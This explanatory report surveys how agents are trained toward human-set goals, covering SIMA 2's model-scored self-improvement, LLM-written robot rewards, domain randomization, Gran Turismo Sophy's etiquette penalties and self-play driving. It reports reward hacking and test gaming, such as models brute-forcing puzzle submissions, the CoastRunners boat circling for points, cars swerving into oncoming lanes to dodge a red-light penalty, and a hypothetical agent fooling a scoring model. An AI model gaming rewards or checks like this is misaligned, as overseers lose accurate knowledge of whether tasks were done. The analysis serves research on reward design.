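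Suppose the courier has to find out whether it may leave parcels with a neighbour, and one resident is grateful when it does while another finds it careless. The prompt in WITNESS instructs the model to treat different results from the same action in the same situation as a contradiction to resolve. That is good advice in a game with one fixed rule, but in the town both residents may be right about what they want, and the courier cannot resolve their disagreement by finding a better hypothesis.

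The norm can also change. After a few thefts, everyone on the street may want parcels left only with the person who ordered them. The courier's hypothesis used to be correct, and nothing it can see on the doorstep shows that this has changed.

The feedback is probably the largest difference. WITNESS marks every submitted path right or wrong and highlights the squares that caused the error. When Ning and colleagues let models write code, some relied heavily on this feedback, writing programs that submitted one path after another until the game accepted one. Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 55.3 when the researchers stopped counting levels solved by such programs or by unattended scripts. A courier can't try every doorstep, because each wrong one annoys somebody. An annoyed resident may say nothing and order from another firm next time, so the courier never learns that it broke a norm.

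It could ask, of course. But a model gets no practice at that in WITNESS or ARC-AGI-3, since neither has anyone who could answer.

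## SIMA 2: goals given in words and success judged by a model

SIMA 2 is an agent that plays video games with a person, who tells it what to do in ordinary words. If a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask what the person meant, which no player in WITNESS or ARC-AGI-3 could do. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how the agent learned to follow requests and how well it plays games that are new to it.

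Goals in ordinary words don't come with a score, unlike XLand's formulas. A commercial game may count coins or kills, but it has no counter for "find a campfire" or "go to the red house", so the team had to find other ways to judge success.

### Playing from the screen

The agent receives video of the game and the user's instructions, as a human player would. It has no access to object positions or anything else the game keeps in memory. It responds by writing text, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can also write a reply to the user, or write out some reasoning before it acts. The network is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's faster language models, which can also process images. The team chose it because the agent has to act quickly in a live game.

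The first SIMA had the same screen and controls. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, wanted an agent that could do anything a person can do in any simulated 3D world. With a human-style interface, they didn't have to build a new one for every game. SIMA 1 could follow short instructions such as "go to the campfire" but couldn't reply. It had learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words in the descriptions of its training games.

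### Imitation first, then reward

SIMA 2 trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including the survival game Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the training data was recordings of people playing. Some played freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching and giving instructions while the other carried them out.

The pairs give cleaner evidence of what an instruction means, because one person asks for something before the other does it. A player who labels their own clip afterwards might call it "gather berries" even if they were looking for wood and came across the berries by chance.

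Recordings show key presses but not the thinking behind them, so the team had the larger Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue that matched what was on the screen for a fairly small number of good clips. These clips also include moments when the player does nothing, so that the agent learns to stand still once it has finished. The team trained the agent to imitate all this material, mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities.

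Reinforcement learning came last. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction, and a program that checked the outcome. Hired participants explored the area around a random starting point and suggested tasks, and the team kept those that a person could finish in time. The agent earned reward for passing the check or for correctly answering a question about the scene. People therefore chose many of the goals, but the rewards still followed written rules.

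Checking whether an agent has completed a task is awkward in commercial games. The research simulators reveal where every object is, but commercial games usually don't, so the team's checking program has to read the text on the screen or look at pixel colours and key presses. For SIMA 2, the team made many of these checks stricter. Where it makes sense, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit how much the agent may do after finishing. Otherwise an agent that clicked through menus at random could pass a test by briefly opening the right one.

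For some tasks, a program can't detect whether an attempt succeeded, so people watch a video of it and decide. The team collects five ratings per video because the raters don't always agree.

### Games outside the training set

In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The more interesting tests used games it had not trained on. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. The team also used 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo collection, each with 15 starting configurations.

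SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In MineDojo it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, whereas SIMA 1 completed tasks in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. A category can count as completed even if many of the attempts in it fail, so these results don't show that SIMA 2 reliably does half of what people ask in Minecraft.

The team also tested video game players who had never played either game. On their first attempts at a subset of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in MineDojo and 32% in ASKA. The team concludes that the agent's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored poorly.

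The comparison with people also calls for caution because Gemini had seen a lot of Minecraft material in training, while the participants were new to the game. ASKA is the fairer test, because it only became available in June 2024. Participants had usually learned the mechanics and the layout of the world within two or three tasks, so the team counted only first attempts. This is sensible, but it leaves out people's ability to learn quickly.

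SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game that was also new to it, but a person gave it instructions along the way, so it didn't have to plan the whole stretch by itself. It worked out how to use an unfamiliar suction tool by reading the on-screen prompts. The agent still struggles with long tasks, partly because it keeps only a short memory of what has happened.

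DeepMind's games research in 2026 is partly about this weakness. Google has bought a minority stake in the maker of EVE Online, a space game that has run for over 20 years. In Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*, Adrian Bolton of the SIMA Team says the game requires skills that AI has not fully mastered, including long-term planning and continual learning. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) add in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the company is working with developers on new kinds of gameplay.

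### What came from games and what came from text

SIMA 2 combines Gemini's original training with training in games, so its success alone doesn't show that skill from games carries over. Gemini's original training may have been enough to play the games. To check, the team tested Gemini models without the SIMA training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and the stronger Pro model on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Evidently, a model that can explain how to chop down a tree still needs training to do it with a keyboard and mouse.

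These scores come from the ten training environments, so they show only that practice in a set of games helps a great deal in those same games. How much it helps in a new game is less clear without the untrained models' scores in ASKA and MineDojo.

Other abilities came from the text Gemini was trained on. When a user asked for "the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red one and walked there. It learned to walk from the games, but Gemini already linked tomatoes with red. The agent can also follow instructions in French or in emojis, although all its gameplay data was in English. SIMA 1 had none of these abilities, but its training was also less varied, so the language model can't explain the whole difference between the two agents.

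The game training weakened some of SIMA 2's general abilities. The table shows the percentage change in its scores on three tests of general ability, relative to the original Gemini model. A fall from 50 correct answers to 40, for example, would appear as −20%.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
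| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, but that seems too mild for the science score, which dropped by almost a fifth. Still, the agent kept most of its ability, and training on actions alone can do far more damage. None of the three tests measures how well the agent understands a request, so we can't tell whether the abilities that matter most for human-set goals also declined.

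A newer result shows how much a language model can do when other software handles the seeing and moving. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a much more recent Gemini model the goal of defeating the game's final dragon, and the agents succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents wrote short programs instead of pressing keys. An existing software library gave them exact information about nearby blocks and creatures, even those behind solid rock, and planned their routes.

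It was a single run on Easy difficulty, and the model had already learned a lot about Minecraft from text. Faldor and colleagues also write that playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. Still, their agents had no Minecraft-specific training, so knowledge from text and programming skill seem to have been enough once the library handled perception and movement. A courier would be in a similar position with a self-driving van and a complete map of every garden, and would only have to work out what the residents want.

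### One model sets the task, another scores it

Checking programs take time to write, and new demonstrations take even more of people's time. The SIMA Team therefore tried letting the agent improve in ASKA without either. The loop uses three models:

- The task setter, a Gemini model, looks at the current situation and proposes something the agent could probably do, such as picking up some sticks.
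- SIMA 2 attempts it.
- Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100 according to a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success.

The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can identify skills that are still weak and assign more practice on them. For example, ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 performed poorly with it until the task setter assigned more tasks that used it.

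The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The scores depend on people indirectly, because the team adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos in a small collection. After that, nobody had to watch the individual attempts. The scoring model is a form of reward model, although the human judgements were used to refine its prompt, not to train a network from scratch.

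To measure progress, the team first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours of experience in ASKA.

The same model provided both the training reward and the final scores, which weakens this result. Suppose, for example, that an agent learning to put out a campfire succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. If the model correctly labels all 10 as successes but also labels one in ten of the 90 failures as a success, then 9 of the 19 attempts labeled as successes, almost half, are actually failures.

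If these mistakes are random, they don't push the agent in any particular direction and probably do little harm. But if the scoring model tends to score the fire as out whenever it is out of view, the agent can earn points by turning away from the fire. The harder the agent optimizes the score, the more likely it is to discover this trick, and the final test would also count it as a success.

Better evidence that the agent learned something comes from a test in ASKA. The team ran the full loop, including the task setter, and then had a person instruct the improved agent through the game's early stages. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Building a shelter requires the right materials and menu steps, so the agent couldn't have succeeded just by producing a video that looked convincing. The scores were therefore accurate enough to teach real skills,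 at least for tasks whose results are easy to see.

Outside confirmation would be useful, but Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement that preceded the paper, offered early access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

For the commenter's idea, the loop is an advance over a game score because a trainer can ask for anything that can be put into words, without first writing a test for it. The scoring model also reflects some of what people usually care about. For example, a model trained on text about gardens might well give a courier a lower score for driving through one, even if nobody had mentioned gardens when setting the goal.

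The rubric would do less well with wishes that are particular to one street. Suppose the courier takes a longer path because one resident's dog is afraid of vans. On video this looks like an unnecessary detour, so the rubric could lower the score for the behaviour the resident wanted. This problem hardly arises in ASKA, because the tasks come from a model and nobody has a personal stake in the outcome. The experiment tests whether behaviour fits the words of an instruction, but not whether it suits the person who gave it. A small collection of preferences gathered in advance can't settle that for every user.

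### Worlds that only look real

The SIMA Team also tried the agent in worlds made by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image. Some of these scenes look like photographs of streets or forests, and SIMA 2 could reach places in them that a user named. The team describes what the agent did in these first tests but does not give a success rate.

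The team did score the self-improvement loop in Genie 3. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was then tested in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and it beat the original agent on most of the new ones, so the improvement carried over to scenes of a different kind. But the scores again came from the Gemini model that had supplied the reward, and this time there was no shelter or other game milestone to confirm them.

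A photorealistic scene also tests only part of what an agent needs in the real world. The agent still moves by pressing keys, and it can't drop anything heavy or wear out a motor. Google DeepMind presents navigation and tool use as building blocks for future robots, but the SIMA 2 experiments involved no physical robot. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, was open to the idea but noted that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

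## Walking robots trained in simulation

Roboticists often train a walking policy in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, and then transfer it to a real robot. SIMA 2 was never transferred to a robot in this way. The transfer causes a physical distribution shift, because the robot's real motors are weaker or stronger than the simulated ones and its feet slip differently.

The main case here is the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. People described how it should move, and a language model turned their descriptions into reward code. Because this code stands in for what a person asked for, the case tests both whether the skill carries over and whether the reward matches the request.

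### A language model writes the reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short description of a task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what a reward can measure. The method then runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes 16 reward functions, written as ordinary program code.
2. For each one, reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation, and a separate task score rates the result.
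3. A program takes the best reward and lists how each of its parts, and the task score, changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads these statistics and writes 16 revised versions.

The loop tries 80 rewards over five rounds. The statistics matter because a single score doesn't show which part of a reward went wrong. When GPT-4 saw only the task score, results on one group of tasks fell by an average of 28.6%.

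*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up, prints one such revision in full. The task was to balance the simulated robot on a large ball. GPT-4's first reward function gave a fixed amount whenever the robot's body was high enough, added a bonus for keeping its feet near the top of the ball, and slightly penalized jerky movement. After reading the statistics, GPT-4 multiplied the penalty by five and made the height reward increase smoothly with height. The average task score over the training run rose from 115 to 407.

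Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The experts' rewards may not be very hard to beat, since 89% of the researchers and practitioners in a survey that Ma and colleagues cite considered their own rewards suboptimal. All 29 tasks were in simulation, so these results can't show whether the skills carry over to a real robot.

The benchmarks, not GPT-4, defined success. Each came with a task score, and the loop kept whichever reward led to the highest score. On many tasks this score is just 1 for success and 0 for failure, which gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from. GPT-4 contributed by finding a reward that guides the robot toward success in small steps.

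### From the simulator to a five-metre track

In DrEureka, the Go1 had to run forward at 2 metres per second. A policy trained with the original Eureka method reached 1.83 m/s in simulation, where it had learned to move with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground. With the same policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line, so its speed was 0.0 m/s.

The reward code made this possible. The robot earned points for matching the target speed and lost points for abrupt commands and for rotating its body. The code had no term for torso height, so there was no penalty for dragging a hip.

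Ma and colleagues then added a safety instruction to the request. It told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot, that the torso should stay level and about 34 cm above the ground, and that the legs should move smoothly within their limits. This time GPT-4 multiplied five terms, each between 0 and 1:

r = speed × height × level × joint limits × smoothness

The height term is e^(−5d), where d is the torso's distance in metres from the 34 cm target. If the torso is 10 cm too low, this term is about 0.61, so the robot loses about 39% of its reward even at the perfect speed. If any joint leaves its permitted range, the reward is zero.

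The second addition was domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges for the physics parameters. The team trained policies with each set and tested them on a real five-metre track.

| Training set-up | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety instruction only | 1.21 | 4.17 |
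| Both, average of the 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Both, best of the 16 sets | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Reward and randomization designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The safety instruction lowered the speed in simulation slightly, from 1.83 to 1.70 m/s, but without it the real robot fell over instead of walking. Randomization added another 0.45 m/s on average. The average is a fairer figure than the best set's result, since the team could only identify that set by trying all of them on the real robot. The comparison doesn't include randomization with the original reward, so we can't tell whether randomization alone would have prevented the falls.

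The first policy's fall looks like a failure of skill, as in the courier's accident in the snow, but unlike the courier's goal, the policy's reward was also wrong. Anyone watching the simulation would have preferred a robot that walked on its feet, and the reward had no term for that preference. The bad gait worked in simulation but made the robot fall on the real floor.

The correction also depended on human knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the reward code and balanced its terms, but people had to know that torso height mattered and what it should be.

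### Why varying the physics helps

Let ξ (xi) stand for one setting of the simulator, including its friction, gravity, motor strength and so on. Before each attempt, the program draws a ξ from a distribution P. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average:

max over π of E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from P

J_ξ(π) is the expected return, as defined in the report's first formula, when the policy π acts in a simulator with setting ξ. The policy doesn't receive ξ as input, so it can't memorize a separate solution for each setting.

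Suppose friction is the only thing that varies, and the robot can choose between three gaits. The numbers are invented and show how many metres the robot covers in a fixed time.

| Gait | Rubber mat | Wooden floor | Wet tiles | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Short steps | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the simulator contains only the wooden floor, the robot learns to take long strides and falls as soon as it steps on wet tiles. If the simulator samples the first three floors equally, long strides average 6.7 metres, short steps 7.3 and the shuffle 3, so the robot learns to take short steps, which are slower on wood but also work on the tiles.

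The robot still falls on ice. Ice was not among the sampled floors, so performance on it did not count toward the average, and nothing in training favored keeping the shuffle, the only gait that works there. Randomization therefore helps only if the real floor behaves like one of the sampled floors.

Even adding ice as a fourth floor may not be enough, because short steps then average 5.5 metres and still beat the shuffle. The robot keeps taking short steps because they work so well on the other floors, so it still falls on ice after practising on it many times.

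A policy with a memory could do better than any single gait by taking a few steps, detecting how much its feet slip, and then switching to the best gait for that floor. It would average (10 + 10 + 6 + 3) / 4 = 7.25 metres, minus whatever distance it loses during the first few steps.

### How much to vary

Making the ranges as wide as possible worked badly on the Go1. Ma and colleagues first took a policy trained under standard physics, changed one parameter at a time, and recorded the values at which it could still do the task. GPT-4 then proposed narrower ranges within these limits. For friction, the limits were 0 and 10, and one of GPT-4's proposals was 0.5 to 5, which was meant to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt.

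Policies trained on the full ranges averaged 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.66 m/s for those trained on ranges GPT-4 chose. When GPT-4 chose without knowing the limits, the average fell to 0.09 m/s. Fifteen of the 16 resulting policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Training for unrealistic floors can make a robot use far too much force on ordinary ones.

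The simulator doesn't have to copy the real world exactly, though. In its hardest test, the Go1 walked on a yoga ball, which is soft and hollow, but the simulator could only represent a rigid ball. The prompt described this difference, and GPT-4 varied the ball's bounciness, among other properties. The real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, longer than its 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random pushes made the task harder. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for over four minutes.

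In the lab, a person held the robot on a horizontal leash to keep it within a small area, so it wasn't entirely on its own. Still, the simulated balls were all rigid, and some were evidently similar enough to the soft real ball for the skill to carry over.

### Our world as the 10,001st

Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who co-wrote *Eureka* and *DrEureka*, has made a much stronger claim for this approach, suggesting that an agent that masters 10,000 simulated worlds may treat ours as the 10,001st.

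How the worlds differ must matter, as well as how many there are. XLand's 4,000 worlds, for instance, all shared the same physics. In the friction example, training on 10,000 kinds of dry floor would not have prepared the robot for ice. The claim is more plausible if the worlds differ from one another in the same ways that the real world differs from them.

An older OpenAI experiment supports this version. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software computed the moves to solve the cube, so the hand only had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

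The program started with a single setting based on measurements of the real hand and adjusted the ranges during training. It repeatedly tested the policy at the edge of one parameter's range, widening the range if the policy did well and narrowing it if the policy did badly. In simulation, policies that trained on wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly. This may partly explain why very wide ranges helped the hand but not the Go1, whose ranges stayed fixed throughout training.

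On the simpler task of turning a block to a requested position, the real hand averaged 13.3 successes in a row with this method, compared with 2.7 using manually tuned ranges and the same training time and computing power. The policy also had a memory and seemed to use it much as the imaginary walker does. In simulation, the first flip of a cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then sped up again.

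The cube itself was much harder. The best policy completed a full scramble, which the researchers treat as equivalent to solving the cube, in two of ten trials, and at least half a scramble in six. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported how its faces were turned. When the system also had to rely on cameras for this, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. The Rubik's cube training had by then accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, yet the hand clearly did not perform in the real world as it would have in another simulation.

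Newer results are better, at least for simpler movements. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and an instruction in words. The model learned by imitating 1.7 million demonstrations that scripted planners produced in simulated rooms with varied lighting, textures, camera positions and friction. Its training data included no recordings of real robots.

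MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real-world pick-and-place trials. π0.5, a leading openly available model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%. These are Ai2's own tests, but they covered four real settings at two institutions and used objects that were new to the model.

*MolmoB0T* attributes the lead to the simulated data, but this explanation seems only partly right. Ai2 also trained an older model design on the same kind of data, and that model reached 46.5%, only slightly above π0.5. Much of MolmoBot's lead therefore probably comes from the model itself. MolmoBot started from a network already trained on many images and captions, so its knowledge of what things look like didn't all come from simulation.

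MolmoBot also learned by imitation, so its results don't show that skill learned from a simulated reward transfers equally well. It was much weaker at opening doors. A version specialized for this task opened a real door in two of nine trials, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

The results with the robot hand and arm make it hard to argue that a robot always needs real-world practice. They are less informative about human-set goals, because success meant the same thing in the real trials as in training. Someone had already decided that the robot should turn the cube or move the cup. Even if the real world were like one more of the Go1's simulated worlds, the robot would run very well but could not tell whether anyone wanted it to run there.

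### Solving a simulator and learning outside it

The Go1 finished training before it touched the track and did not learn further in the real world, whereas the commenter had expected the agent to keep learning there.

In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers often blur two uses of a simulator. Some researchers want to solve the simulator, which means finding the best possible policy for it by any means the software allows. Others use it as a proxy to find out how well an algorithm would learn in a setting they don't control, such as a factory or a data centre. The paper deliberately leaves aside a third use, which is copying a finished policy from a simulator to a robot.

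When the goal is to solve a simulator, researchers can run a thousand copies at once, return to any earlier state, or try several actions from the same state. An agent learning in the real world can do none of these things, so an experiment meant to stand in for the real world shouldn't use them. Many popular algorithms rely on them, and their papers often don't mention this limitation.

Success also means something different in a simulator than in the real world. Researchers solving a simulator can save the best policy found during training and ignore everything that happened before or after. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learning curve on which such a policy performs well even though the agent gets worse as it keeps learning. In the real world, the reward earned during learning counts too, so a courier that wrecked 50 vans before finding a perfect route would do terribly, even though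 it would do very well if only its best policy counted.

By these criteria, Eureka solves simulators. It trains policies with 80 different rewards and keeps the best, which would make no sense on a street full of people. DrEureka adds the transfer to a real robot, but all the learning still happens beforehand. OpenAI's robot hand comes closest to learning during use, since its memory adapts to the cube it is holding. But it learns how the cube moves, and its goal stays fixed.

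### Who judges the robot

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator's exact score may not match what people want, and they tried replacing it with written comments. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people who hadn't been involved then compared videos of the result with videos of the best runner from the automatic loop. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slower but looked safer and more stable.

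This was a small test of a single skill, and nobody used the robot in daily life afterwards. But it needed very little human judgement, because the person commented on a few finished policies instead of scoring every attempt. The comments became code that anyone can read and correct.

Outside the simulator, even simple tasks are hard to score automatically. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that language models write for robots and other physical systems. In one benchmark it cites, 13 detectors based on models that process images and text judged whether a robot had succeeded at handling an object. The best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. If such a detector supplied the reward, a robot could learn a lot of wrong behavior from the detector's errors.

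The survey also cites an analysis of failed attempts, about a quarter of which involved a faulty test of success. The test either required something that wasn't in the instruction or contradicted the instruction, so some of those robots may have done exactly what they were told.

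## Two racing games: turning "race well" into a reward

A racing game may need a separate test of success even though it keeps score, because the score can measure something other than what people mean by racing well. OpenAI found this in 2016 with a boat game called CoastRunners. Sony's researchers, who later trained a racing agent called Gran Turismo Sophy, knew from the start that the game's own signals were incomplete, because drivers are also supposed to be fair to each other and human judges decide what counts as fair.

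Both agents ended up outscoring people, so these cases are mostly about whether the reward says what people want.

### A boat that never finishes

Most people would say the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players get no points for progress along the course, only for hitting targets beside the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the company assumed the score would reflect the goal anyway and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

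The trained boat found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit. It turned in a large circle, knocking over each target just as the target reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a goal easier to learn. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that it rewards changes in a quantity that depends only on the current state, such as the distance left to the finish. With a potential-based reward, a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing overall (ignoring discounting), because it loses on one half of the circle what it gained on the other. The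 targets in the lagoon were different because they gave points again on every lap.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations and a small amount of human feedback. Another suggestion, close to the commenter's idea, was to train an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, for example that the point of a race is usually to finish it. But OpenAI recognized that if leaving the road carries little penalty in most racing games, the agent might conclude that it also matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. The courier could likewise conclude that damage to gardens matters little.

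### Putting a steward's judgement into numbers

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation series with realistic driving physics. Judges called stewards review collisions in races and decide whether to penalize anyone. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rules are ambiguous and that stewards consider a lot of context, such as how the contact affects the cars right afterwards. A little accidental contact is normal. The game signals to the agent that two cars have touched, but not whether anyone was to blame.

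The team therefore wrote a reward with eight parts and adjusted their weights by hand for each track.

| Part of the reward | When it applies | How large it is |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Moving along the track | Metres gained; nothing while off course |
| Passing bonus | Gaining or losing ground on a nearby car | Metres gained, or minus metres lost |
| Off-course penalty | Leaving the track | Grows with speed |
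| Wall penalty | Touching a wall | Grows with contact time and the square of speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty (not at Sarthe) | Tyres sliding sideways | Grows with the amount of slip |
| Any-collision penalty | Touching another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end penalty | Hitting a car in front | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting-collision penalty (Sarthe only) | Hitting a car from behind or the side on a straight, or colliding in a curve unless another car ran into the agent from behind | Fixed |

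Sarthe, the circuit of the Le Mans 24-hour race, was the fastest of the three tracks. The passing bonus prevents a loop like the boat's, because an agent that drops behind a car and overtakes it again loses as much as it gains. The last three rows are the part of the reward closest to etiquette. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the relative speed, so running into a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second is penalised 100 times as much as doing so at 1 metre per second.

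The team first tried to assign blame for collisions. As its rules became more detailed, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive, probably because the agents had no reason to avoid collisions that the rules excused. An agent could, for example, hold its line through a corner and let the other driver hit it. For the final races, the team penalized every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably find unacceptable. At Sarthe, simply raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent timid, so the team gave that track its own penalty.

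The choice of opponents also mattered. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. But a person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has only followed copies of itself isn't prepared for this, so it runs into the human driver and gets a penalty. Sophy therefore also trained against earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. It became too aggressive when it trained against the built-in drivers alone, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

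### Two matches, and what Sophy learned

Four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on 2 July 2021. Sophy had already beaten top players in solo time trials, but the human team won this match 86 points to 70. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy's team won 104 to 52.

Changes to the penalties probably explain only part of this turnaround. Between the matches, Wurman and colleagues made what they describe as small changes to the rewards and the agent's inputs. They also used a larger network, improved the training and chose better opponents, and they don't separate the effects of these changes.

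Penalties did affect how Sophy drove, though. When the team removed parts of the collision penalties in a separate test, the agent became noticeably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged these versions far too unsportsmanlike.

Sophy's training gave it information about etiquette only through the list of penalties, and the two can differ. An agent that expects a penalty for every collision may give way even when a steward would blame the other driver. And if it blocks another car unfairly without touching it, none of the collision penalties applies. To find out whether Sophy had learned etiquette or only the penalties, the team would have needed to test it in situations where the penalties and the stewards' judgments differ.

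Sophy trained on a written reward, but people who understood etiquette also helped set the standard for choosing which version would race. The team saved thousands of policies during training and used automatic tests to narrow them down. A committee then looked at rankings, plots and videos of the rest and picked those that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Finally, test drivers raced the remaining candidates, and their impressions counted towards the choice.

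Some of the difficulty remained. The start at Sarthe was so chaotic with human drivers that the team tried many versions of the reward before the test drivers accepted one. In October, Sophy used the gentler policy trained with that reward for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a more competitive one. The leading Sophy still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but went on to win. In that race, the four Sophys got two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans got one penalty and two warnings. One race is too little evidence to say which side was more polite.

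Sony's newer work gives the user some of this control. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained an agent for Gran Turismo 7 whose reward has a fixed part for racing and an adjustable part for style:

r = r_task + θ₁ r_style1 + θ₂ r_style2 + …

Each θ (theta) is the weight given to one driving style, such as saving fuel or sparing the tyres. The program picks new weights at the start of each training episode and shows them to the agent, so a single policy learns the whole range. After training, a user can change a weight and get different behaviour immediately. For instance, a negative weight on sparing the tyres makes the car drift through corners.

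Aggressiveness works slightly differently, in that two of the numbers set the size of a zone around each opponent where the agent is penalized. A user who finds it too pushy can enlarge the zone without retraining the agent, which is useful because people disagree about how aggressive racing should be. But users can adjust only what the designers included, and stewards judge fairness by more than the distance between cars.

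### Self-play on public roads

Road traffic also depends on conventions, and agents have recently learned to drive in simulation without any examples of human driving. The best-known system is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), whose simulated cars learn by driving among one another. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), they covered 1.6 billion km in ten days of training. Like Sony's coachable agent, each car receives its own reward weights as input. The weights vary from car to car, so the simulated streets contain both careful and reckless drivers.

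Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that Gigaflow's cars drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents. They tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their car. Their models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and did much worse. The better ones scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

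Some of the failures at traffic lights resemble the boat's. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a line across the lane, and the reward penalizes cars for crossing it. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so some cars avoided it by swerving into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in the tests and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the others arose because the test defined running a red light more strictly than training did. An agent doesn't necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward, since Gigaflow had very few violations with a traffic-light reward that Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar.

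Some of the conduct people expect emerged without a specific reward. In 128 test scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from that lane only once. But in 63 scenes where a car on a side road met one on the main road, the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. There were no collisions. Hiding the lines that mark who should give way changed the outcome in only one scene.

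This makes sense given how the cars learned. Two cars avoid a crash just as well when the wrong one gives way, as long as they agree which one will, and copies of the same policy can agree without looking at road markings. But a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. Pedestrians can't be sure the car will stop either, since it stopped for only 39% of those waiting at a crossing.

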